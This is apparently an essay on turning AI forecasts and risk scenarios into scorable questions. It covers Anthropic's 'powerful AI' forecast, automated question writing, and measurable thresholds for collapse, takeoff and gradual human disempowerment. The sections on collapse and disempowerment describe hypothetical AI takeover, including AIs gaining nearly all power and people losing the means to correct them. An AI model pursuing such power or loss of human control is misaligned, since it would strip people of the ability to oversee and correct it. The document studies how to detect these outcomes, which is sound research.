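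Underspecified criteria are clearly worded but don't cover every possible outcome. The guide's example is a question that resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. These criteria don't cover an article that finds it does better in a few domains and worse in most. Scenarios about a "leading" AI company have a similar gap. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog, run by the group behind *AI 2027*, doubted that any company could still be called the leader, because different companies are ahead in different areas.

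A spurious resolution happens when a freak event satisfies the wording. The guide's example is the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?", which could resolve yes if the US government nationalised Ford to save its car factories and Ford happened to have a self-driving research division. Trivial pathways are harder to spot because nothing odd needs to happen. The answer to a question about when AI will beat people at the game Angry Birds depended mostly on whether anybody competent would enter the yearly contest, since few researchers were entering, and less on how well machines handle physics. Similarly, "no AI has done X by 2028" may be true only because nobody tried X.

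A criterion can also match a forecast's wording but miss its intended meaning because the proxy was poor from the start. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, says this hadn't happened and that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20–40%, even though it was probably writing most of the code they committed. So AI could write 90% of code while programmers remained nearly as necessary as before, and most people wouldn't have taken the forecast to mean that.

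Thresholds can also be too strict. The guide compares asking when AI could do 100% of jobs with asking when it could do 99.999%. The answers might be decades apart because of a few jobs like "underwater basket weaving".

### "Because of AI"

In the insurance paragraph, the fall in jobs and the reason for it need to be scored separately. If a recession eliminates a third of adjusters, the scenario correctly predicted the job losses but wrongly attributed them to AI agents. A grader who scored the whole sentence would have to mark it simply right or wrong.

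A single adjective can add a causal claim to a prediction. One open prediction in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, is that an "AI-led" cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. To resolve it, somebody must judge whether AI led the attack as well as whether the theft happened. The usual solution is to name a body whose attribution counts, such as a government agency investigating the attack. This is easy, but the prediction is then scored on what the agency says, and the parties involved may have reasons to give a slanted account. For example, an insurer that is cutting staff might prefer to tell investors that the cuts are due to its AI agents rather than to falling sales.

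A comparison is better when the data exist. Suppose that insurers which adopted agents employed 80% of adjusters in 2026 and have since cut those jobs by 40%, while the other insurers have cut theirs by 15%. The total fall is

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 35\%.$$

If the adopters would otherwise have cut 15% too, the agents account for $0.8 \times (40\% - 15\%) = 20$ of those 35 percentage points, or 57%, and the causal claim in the table is true. That assumption is the weak point, because insurers in financial trouble might be the keenest to automate, and they would have cut more jobs anyway.

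*AI safety forecasting questions* mostly avoids the problem. It defines the share of labour automated as the fraction of the human hours worked in 2023 that would no longer be needed, in a later year, to produce the same kinds of output or close substitutes. Its example is secretarial work in 1960, of which perhaps 95% has gone, partly because people now draft their own emails. AI did not produce that saving in hours, so a grader who uses this definition has dropped "because of AI" from the claim and should say so.

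### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

The Redwood Research post is a good example of operationalising another party's forecast. The forecast came from Anthropic, which told the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei summarises the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even someone who could see the future would need much of that description clarified before they could judge whether the forecast had come true.

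The post translates the description into work that such AI could take over: all or nearly all AI research and development, the part of a given company's scientific research that can be done remotely in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or charitably the first half. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast is clearly false. But AI might automate AI research by then and still be unable to do most remote white-collar jobs. The post treats AI research as the clearest test, but doesn't say outright how to resolve a split result.

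Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast, and its wording varied between "we expect" and the much weaker "could emerge as soon as". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* settles on a probability of about 50%. One commenter on the post had the impression that Anthropic was only loosely committed to the forecast.

The post then works backwards to predictions that people could check sooner, using the events of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI of roughly this ability arrives in September 2027. In October 2025, real AI progress seemed about four months behind the scenario, which put it at the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that AI arrives. For powerful AI to arrive at the start of March 2027, those 27 months of events had to happen in about 16 months, or 60% of the time. In the compressed timeline, research engineers at AI companies work 1.8 times as fast by March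 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and around 5 times as fast by September. AI fully automates their work in December 2026 and the rest of AI research in February 2027.

The author gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of around 6%, mainly because this timeline was far ahead of existing trends, and expected December 2026 to look the way the timeline described March 2026. The author also said in advance how they would react to being wrong, which few forecasters do. If the June 2026 milestones came true, the 6% would rise to perhaps 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

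The main weakness of these milestones is that Redwood reconstructed them and Anthropic never endorsed them. A missed milestone is therefore evidence against a fast timeline, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made a false forecast. The milestones are also hard for outsiders to check, as the post admits about the speed-up of engineers.

Both sides have since changed their forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A grader should log Amodei's statement as a new forecast and still resolve his old one in July 2027.

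### Letting AI write the questions

This work is slow, but AI can now do much of it when the source is news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts. For each of these, an AI agent searched the web and proposed a handful of rough questions, 14,073 in total. A second agent gave each question definitions, dates and a source.

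Further agents then checked the results. A question was kept only if it was rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and the checker was very certain that an AI agent could resolve it. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, or about 11%. They covered events between October and December 2025, such as whether NATO forces would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved every question, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 looked at the 131 on which they disagreed.

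To measure quality, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The expert judged that three should be annulled because the required data weren't available. The estimate adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample, giving $(3+1)/(100+2) = 3.9\%$ bad questions, or "approximately 96%" good ones. The automatic resolver made four mistakes on the same sample, for an estimated error rate of $5/102 = 4.9\%$, or about 95% accuracy. With a sample this small, the true rates of bad questions and resolver errors could plausibly be about 8% and 10%.

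The 96% figure is the share of questions that somebody managed to resolve. When forecasters rated 149 of the questions directly, they accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Both results can be right, because a question with an ambiguous threshold can still be resolved when the outcome is far from that threshold. About 71% of the questions resolved no, so the baseline for the 95% figure is the roughly 70% that a resolver would have scored by always answering "no".

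The resolver struggled most with obscure events that hadn't made the news. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they found no reports of it, and checking properly required searching the database itself.

### When the source is a long scenario

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that generates questions from facts stated in a news article, for models that haven't seen it. The article supplies the answer to each question. When a question comes from a scenario instead, the grader has to wait for the outcome, because the scenario contains only its author's guess.

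Faithfulness also matters much more when scoring a scenario than when testing forecasters. Bosse and colleagues told their agents that staying faithful to the original question was desirable, but that quality came first and that they should be willing to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. That is sensible for testing forecasters, but it would be wrong for scoring the insurance paragraph. If forecasters expected about 5% of adjusters' jobs to go, the agent might replace "a third" with 5%, and the scenario would get credit for a much smaller decline than the one it described. A grader can keep the original threshold for scoring the scenario and write a second question for the forecasters.

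Strict filtering can also bias which claims get scored. Discarding 89% of candidate questions is harmless when there is always more news, but a scenario has a fixed set of claims, and those that survive are likely to be the easiest to check. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* acknowledges this bias in its own grades, which favour quantitative claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

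Claims are also easy to miss when they are scattered through a long text. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) compares a person's extraction of claims from "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, with that of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025. The person found 33 claims. The model found 29, of which the person judged 23 valid, including two that the person had missed. One of those two was a remark about 2022 in the chapter on 2024. If the two extractions were independent, the overlap of 21 would suggest about $33 \times 23 / 21 \approx 36$ claims in total, so roughly one that both missed. The true total is probably higher, since both would tend to find the obvious claims.

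The model mistakenly merged an AI system's size, cost and training time into a single claim, and it gave a passage about China's plans for Taiwan a date of 2030 that isn't in the text. It also missed the statement that AIs in 2024 "don't do any clever deceptions of humans", a claim that something didn't happen and one of the more important claims for AI risk. Today's models would surely do better, but these errors are still worth checking for.

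*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) reports on 53 claims that its author extracted from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather evidence on the claims every week, but the author personally approves each change of status. Every claim has a page with the original wording, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. Nine claims weren't yet testable after a year. The author also asks readers to point out any misread claims. This is a useful check, but readers have by then seen a year of news, which may affect how they interpret the claims.

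## What would collapse, takeoff and gradual disempowerment look like in measurable terms?

The paragraph about insurers was manageable to turn into measurable predictions because somebody already counts complaints and claims adjusters. The core claims of the three main AI risk scenarios are much broader, and forecasters have tried to make them all measurable. They have exact numbers for collapse, several competing measures for takeoff, and little that works for gradual disempowerment.

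### Collapse

The most exact thresholds come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk had separate thresholds for catastrophe and extinction. A follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, added one for "unrecoverable collapse".

| Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
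| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 humans remain |
| Unrecoverable collapse | World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100 |

The economic threshold of $1 trillion is 99% below world GDP in 2022, which was about $100 trillion. Shared among eight billion people, $1 trillion would be $125 each. But an economy of 15 million survivors earning $60,000 each would also fall below the threshold, since their combined income would be $900 billion. Including that case makes sense if the worry is that humanity has lost most of its potential, but less sense if the worry is that institutions have stopped working.

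The definition passes the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant could see as far ahead as the year 1,002,099. In practice, a grader could check only whether GDP or population had fallen below the threshold, and would have to guess whether it would ever recover.

Most collapse stories are also about something milder, such as courts, elections and police forces that no longer function. The Institute tried to capture this too, in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers asked experts which events would change their minds on AI risk, then turned the answers into forecasting questions. One expert described powerful AI systems wrecking institutions like democracies while people failed to respond adequately. The resulting question requires an AI system with certain general abilities, plus at least one sign of social decline by 2030. These signs include a net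 movement of 2 million people from democratic to autocratic rule and a doubling of riots and attacks on civilians compared with 2022.

A coup in one small country could count as the first sign, even if AI had nothing to do with it. The question also leaves out the inadequate response. So it is easy to resolve, but a yes would be very weak evidence that AI was wrecking institutions.

The objection to the stricter thresholds is that humans could survive, and even prosper, without being in control. A commenter called Ryan raised it in reply to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the Rosenberg study. Ryan thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from an AI takeover. In one of Ryan's scenarios, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and end up with nearly all the power and resources. GDP rises sharply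 and the population stays in the billions, so neither collapse threshold is close to being met.

The Institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's potential. Its advisers from the group most worried about AI thought extinction and collapse covered enough. It had also tried a milder threshold, the death of more than 60% of humans within five years. The two groups were still far apart, with a median forecast of 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics, compared with 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

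They disagreed much less about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The medians were 40% and 30%. Because the time span changed along with the list of outcomes, these figures don't show how much of the agreement came from the wider list.

To measure loss of control directly, the Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 and 2450. Ryan pointed out that this would include a world where people follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. He suggested asking instead whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to, and later added that these AIs must be unintended or badly misaligned successors. This is closer to what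 people fear, but a grader would have to establish whether AIs could do these things even though they hadn't done them.

### Takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of takeoff speed that uses only economic output. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

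Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by

$$1.10 \times 1.20 \times 1.25 \times 1.30 \approx 2.1,$$

so the takeoff was slow. If growth is 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% before the doubling, the first four years multiply output by only 1.25, and the takeoff was fast. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise, any one-year doubling in a growing economy would sit inside a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would be slow.

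"Slow" is relative here. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, when the world economy normally manages around 3%.

This definition is useful because people can apply it without agreeing on what counts as human-level AI, but economic growth may lag behind AI progress. An AI company could automate its own research, and lose control of the resulting AI, before other firms had bought enough of its products to move world GDP. The question might also never resolve if AI raises growth to 10% a year and growth stays at that rate.

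*Conditional Trees* has a question with a closer deadline, based on an expert's suggestion to watch for AI doubling the rate of economic growth. McCaslin and colleagues turned this into two conditions: by the end of 2030, annual real GDP in the US or EU is more than 15% above the highest figure for any earlier year, and software and information services make up more than 15% of US GDP, compared with about 3% in 2020. Using the highest earlier year is useful because it excludes rebounds from recessions. But if US growth doubled from 2% to 4%, as the expert described, the question would still resolve no.

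The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, measures progress inside AI companies instead. Its Automated Coder milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expected this milestone in 2027. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually everything.

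These definitions focus on whether AI can carry research forward without people, which is what matters for a takeoff. They also avoid a list of tests that an AI might pass without being very useful. But no company will ever face the choice they describe, because it can have both the researchers and the AIs, and will want both as long as the researchers add enough to justify their salaries. A company could therefore pass the milestone without laying off any researchers, or lay off half of them to save money while still far from the milestone.

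Asking the company isn't much better, because an executive has a reason to say yes when raising money and no when about to testify before Congress. The answer may also reflect how much the company depends on its AI agents rather than how capable the agents are. If agents have written so much of a company's code that no engineer understands it, the company might well keep the agents and lay off the engineers, even if the agents are mediocre.

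Lifland and colleagues discuss several measurements that could stand in for the preference:

- The pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.
- Self-reported uplift, which is how much more productive employees think AI makes them. Lifland and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic.
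- Automation levels. Anthropic published the percentage of its research and development tasks at different degrees of automation, and how this had changed.

The pace of progress seems the best of these measures, because claims about takeoff are claims about pace. It is also harder to raise than productivity. Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive doesn't make progress 1.7 times as fast if they all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

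The number is still very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Attributing 80% of a twofold speed-up to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$, which Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range. A figure of 1.2 would mean that AI is a useful tool, while 2.4 could mean that a takeoff has started.

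A claim based on this might read: "Before 2029, METR or another outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data publishes a central estimate that AI has made the company's overall AI progress at least five times as fast." This has a source and a date, but it could fail simply because companies stop giving evaluators access, in which case a grader should annul it.

A company could also get closer to measuring the original preference by experiment. It could compare how much research gets done in a week when the staff are on holiday and the agents keep working, and in a week when the staff work without AI. One week is too short to be conclusive, since people can put off the tasks they need AI for. But if the agents regularly got more research done over Christmas than the staff did without them, the hypothetical choice would be much easier to judge.

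### How people could lose influence gradually

A takeoff should at least produce a sharp bend in some graph, but gradual disempowerment may not. People keep large systems serving their interests through explicit influence, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy something, and through implicit influence, which comes from the systems being unable to function without them. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw this distinction, think the implicit kind has more effect and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

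People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work, most of that income stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Competition pushes firms in this direction even if their managers would rather not.

In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems can produce, select and pass on ideas themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting any human community.

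States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who are willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to care what its citizens think. AI could also make protest less effective by helping the state predict and prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with relying on each system to correct the others. If wages collapsed and the state taxed AI companies to pay everybody an income, they argue, people would depend on the state for money just as the state was ceasing to depend on them.

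"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but no longer decide much. Hunger and homelessness would show up in statistics, but the loss of influence among comfortable people might not.

Gradual loss of control has no single event that separates one stage from the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists this lack of a "single defining event" among its main features. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity has no central authority whose defeat would mark the moment control was lost, and describes the loss as an accumulation of small delegations that are often rational. A hospital is right to let AI read its scans if AI makes fewer mistakes, and a grader who counted that as a step towards disempowerment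 would have to count nearly every successful use of AI.

The hard part is distinguishing delegation to AI that people could reverse from delegation they couldn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. There is usually little evidence of whether they could restore it until they try.

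Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* points out, and this assumption is easier to check than the rest of the story. If AI stalled well short of replacing most workers, the process they describe would stall too.

### Four candidate claims and their innocent explanations

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They don't give thresholds or dates, so the claims below add both, with the thresholds chosen for illustration.

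| Claim | Recent level | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US GDP for 2032 is below 50% in the Penn World Table | About 60% | A boom in company profits |
| Individual income and payroll taxes supply less than half of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2033 | Around 85% | Congress brings in high tariffs or a sales tax |
| In 2031, officials catch fewer than half of the errors that auditors plant in AI-drafted US disability benefit decisions | Unknown | Officials never caught many errors |
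| Before 2033, a national government is more than a year late in withdrawing an AI system that its own law required it to withdraw | Unknown | Governments are often late with computer projects |

Labour's share of income could fall below 50% while households still receive the profits as shareholders. To exclude that case, a grader could also require consumer spending to fall from around 70% of GDP to below 60%. But a huge data-centre building programme might push it that low for a few years, and Chinese households have consumed well under half of their country's GDP for decades for reasons unrelated to AI. The extra condition would also wrongly exclude a scenario in which people live comfortably on state benefits. Their consumer spending would stay high, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about exactly those people's loss of leverage.

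The claim could also miss real disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such a team's work drifts away from human values but is better than what people can do by themselves, economically important work drifts too. Labour statistics wouldn't show this drift, because the team's human member would still draw a salary.

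An extreme threshold, like the one in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024), rules out most innocent explanations. The ratio is normally around 60% and fell only to about 51% in April 2020, so even another pandemic probably wouldn't push it below 30%. The 32 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. But a fall that large would be obvious without a forecasting question. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* is more sensitive, with a median forecast of about 10% for 2030, but no official statistic counts workers whom AI has replaced "end-to-end". Another option is to track where forecasts differ from official projections. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Metaculus forecasts on AI and jobs, which include a potential fall in overall employment by 2035 and differ strikingly from the US government's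 projections.

The tax claim tests the part of the mechanism that concerns states. It would need to leave out tariffs and new sales taxes, since people pay those too. Even then, it measures a supposed cause of disempowerment, not the loss itself. Norway, for example, earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. If the claim came true and elections kept changing policy as much as before, that would count against the mechanism.

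The claim about planted errors began as a simpler one, that officials no longer review most decisions. But an official who approves one AI decision every ten seconds is technically reviewing them. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a proposal for governing AI's influence on culture, tries to solve this by requiring that reviewers can override the AI and that they do so at some minimum rate. But reviewers also override an AI less often when it makes fewer mistakes, so a better AI could fail the test. Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor knows how many there are.

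To show whether AI made the reviewers careless, auditors would need to plant errors in decisions drafted by people. They would need to start soon, because a study that begins in 2031 would have no baseline from before most officials used AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice a subtle loss of control until they have given up their authority, and suggests detecting it with methods like longitudinal studies.

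The withdrawal claim is the only one of the four that tests whether people can take a decision back. Governments are often late in replacing ordinary software, so the grader should compare the delay with delays in withdrawing similar systems that don't use AI. The claim would also resolve no if no government ordered an AI system's withdrawal, whether because people were content with AI or because they no longer had the influence to object.

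### The "administrative disempowerment" question

The Institute has already turned one version of this worry into a full set of resolution criteria. An expert in *Conditional Trees* imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their lives, as if they were on a blacklist, and the response is insufficient. The question resolves yes if at least one of these happens by 2030:

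- AI systems in a country keep at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year, or keep domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year.
- They prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
- They restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months.
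- They legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to some type or area of housing or employment for a year.

McCaslin and colleagues give everyday baselines for most of these, which more question writers should do. For example, about 2.5% of Americans of voting age can't vote because of a criminal conviction, so the 5% threshold is about twice the existing level. The baselines also show which conditions matter most. UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If each had belonged to a different person, that would have been about 1.2% of the population. The 1% threshold is therefore not very demanding by itself, and the question is hard to satisfy mainly because people must lose access for a whole year.

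The phrase "AI systems are responsible" is vaguer than the numbers. Suppose a parliament bars children from social media and companies enforce the ban with AI that estimates people's ages. If children make up more than 10% of the population, this might meet the internet condition, but a grader would have to decide whether the AI or the parliament was responsible. Most people would say the parliament was, because the AI only enforces its law. If a dictator used AI to stop opponents from travelling, the loss of freedom would be serious, but most people would likewise hold the dictator responsible rather than the AI.

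The criteria also don't require the response to be insufficient. Suppose a bank's faulty AI froze 1% of a country's accounts and parliament passed an excellent law the following month. If the accounts stayed frozen for a year, the question would resolve yes, even though people had shown that they could still correct the system.

Forecasters have given this question very different probabilities. The study's superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions, gave it 16% on average. Two online versions, both titled *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, stood at 7.9% on Metaculus, with 16 forecasters, and 34% on Manifold, where trading was thin. The differences may be noise from so few participants, but some participants may also have interpreted "responsible" differently. The question ranked first for informativeness among those due by 2030,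 although its high score among the superforecasters came from a single respondent.

It measures sudden exclusion better than gradual disempowerment. In the comfortable version of the Kulveit scenario, everybody can vote, travel and use their bank account, but none of it makes much difference. *Conditional Trees* contains a prompt closer to that scenario, in which measures of friendship, democracy and trust in institutions all fall below their 2023 levels, but the Institute never finished operationalising it.

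### Combining many questions into an index

If no single measurement captures disempowerment, forecasters can combine several. Metaculus, for example, combines forecasts on many questions into a single number, which it calls an index. Its AGI Readiness Index estimates how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030, on a scale from −100 to 100. The people who create an index weight each question by how informative it is and decide whether a yes should raise or lower the index.

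The questions came from a workshop where participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and each chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. After some debate, they narrowed the list to eight, and each participant divided ten points among them. Two questions tied for first, one about legislation that makes AI companies comply with safety policies, audits and transparency rules, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

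A formula that fits this description is

$$I = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i (2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for a question, $w_i$ is its weight, and $s_i$ is 1 if a yes is good news and −1 if it is bad. Take an invented index with a 40% chance of an audit law, a 70% chance of an incident list, and a 50% chance that a leading company closes its safety team. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the index is +2. With weights of 3, 5 and 2 it is +14, and with weights of 7, 1 and 2 it is −10. The forecasts are the same each time, but the world looks fairly ready or somewhat unready depending on how much people value an audit law.

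Metaculus says that authors can weight an index's questions by a measure of how informative each one is, but that the weights can also be completely "vibes-based". It hopes people will disagree with the weights in its first index, because it wants indexes to start arguments about what readiness means.

Adding up the questions also assumes that good news on one can make up for bad news on another. Suppose eight safeguards each have an 80% chance of being in place. An index that averages them stands at +60, which looks reassuring. But if the world is ready only when all eight are in place, and they are independent, the chance that it is ready is $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

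Choosing the questions matters as much as weighting them. The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index combines 153 questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026 (86 forecasters put this at 3.5%). Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the index's transparency but raises a concern about who picks the questions, which is done by a group called Bright Line Watch. For instance, the bribery question specifically mentions cryptocurrency payments, a route that so far has mostly involved Republicans, so either including or omitting it could be partisan.

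The index's figures for 2021–24 have a problem similar to post-hoc fitting, because they measure how many of the events in questions written in 2025 had already happened in those years. People who write such questions tend to think of new dangers, so the earlier years may look safer than they were. The later forecasts don't have this problem. The expected value for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. Because the questions stayed the same, the fall means that forecasters became less worried about those events. According to Astral Codex Ten, a fixed list should become more trustworthy with age, because its writers can't have tailored it to the scandals of 2035.

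An index therefore removes part of the vagueness. Every question on the list has an answer, so the index has a definite value and people can score forecasts of it. It is still unclear whether −10 means "not ready" or 39% means "under threat". The weights reflect somebody's opinion about that, but they look more objective than the same opinion written as a sentence.

For disempowerment, *Memetic Capture* proposes an index of human influence over culture. It measures who produces culture, who selects what people see, how much social time people spend with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. The diversity part gets the highest score when AI-generated culture is at least as varied as a country's human culture was. AI could therefore produce all of a country's culture and still get the highest diversity score, so the overall result depends heavily on the weight given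 to the other parts.

A more cautious way to combine measurements is a dominance order, which ranks one situation above another only if it is at least as good in every relevant respect. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares formal measures of a person's power and finds that a dominance order meets every requirement it can express, but can't rank many pairs of situations. Applied to the table of four claims, a dominance order shows that human influence has fallen, whatever the weights, if labour's share falls, tax revenue shifts away from individuals, officials catch fewer planted errors and governments take longer to withdraw AI systems. If labour's share falls but officials get better at catching errors, there is no overall answer until somebody decides which matters more.

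No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so there are no past cases to help with that decision. Researchers building a democracy index, by contrast, can look at countries where democracy broke down and check which warning signs came first. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the systems they want to measure have no such external reference point.

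## Which early signs tell one scenario from another?

With no past cases of disempowerment to learn from, people have to choose early signs by working out what would happen in each scenario. Many claims that can be scored don't help tell the scenarios apart. For example, "Before 2028, Nvidia will announce an AI chip faster than any it sells today" has an event, a threshold, a date and an obvious source. But it would come true in a takeoff, in a gradual loss of human influence, and very probably in a world where AI progress stalls. A forecaster who gives it 99% will get an excellent Brier score without learning which scenario is happening.

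A diagnostic question has an answer that is much more likely under one scenario than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio measures how far a particular answer should shift a reader's beliefs. But someone choosing which signs to watch doesn't have the answers yet, so they also need to consider how likely each answer is. AI systems openly seizing a parliament would resolve many disagreements, but signs like that would probably appear too late to be useful.

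### What a sign is worth

Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and some sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the reader will raise the 10% to 26%. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 6%. The two results have to average out to the starting point, and they do, since $0.2 \times 26\% + 0.8 \times 6\% = 10\%$. (If they averaged 12%, the reader would already expect to become more worried, and should just say 12% now.)

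A perfect oracle would tell the reader whether the catastrophe happens and so remove all their uncertainty. One measure of that uncertainty is the variance, $p(1-p)$, which is also the Brier score that the reader expects to get. It starts at $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Once the reader knows whether the sign appeared, it will on average be

$$0.2 \times (0.26 \times 0.74) + 0.8 \times (0.06 \times 0.94) = 0.0836.$$

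The sign therefore removes 0.0064 of the original 0.09, or about 7% of what the oracle would remove. The share is low because, although the sign can more than double the reader's estimate, four times out of five it won't appear, and the estimate will then move by only four percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same idea with entropy in place of variance, which amounts to using the log score in place of the Brier score. The entropy of a probability $p$ is $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. If a sign has probability $q$ and would move the reader from $p$ to $p_1$ if it appears and $p_0$ if it doesn't, its value is

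$$\frac{H(p) - \left[q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\right]}{H(p)}.$$

For the same example this gives 8.9%. Dividing by $H(p)$ lets us compare people whose starting probabilities are very different. McCaslin and colleagues point out that someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1%, so without the division every sign would look worthless to that person.

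### Clusters of questions

A single yes-or-no question is rarely enough to separate three or four scenarios. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Scenario planners imagine several futures but usually don't say how likely they are, while forecasters put probabilities on narrow questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing a cluster of short-range questions about the imagined futures, so that the forecasts would show early which one was becoming more likely.

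CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, began trying this on Foretell, a public forecasting site that later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the method. Its staff start with a broad strategic issue and list the drivers that influence it, splitting them into sub-drivers if necessary. For each one they choose signals, which are specific metrics or events that show how the driver is trending, and turn these into forecasting questions. They then combine the forecasts into a report, dashboard or index on the original issue.

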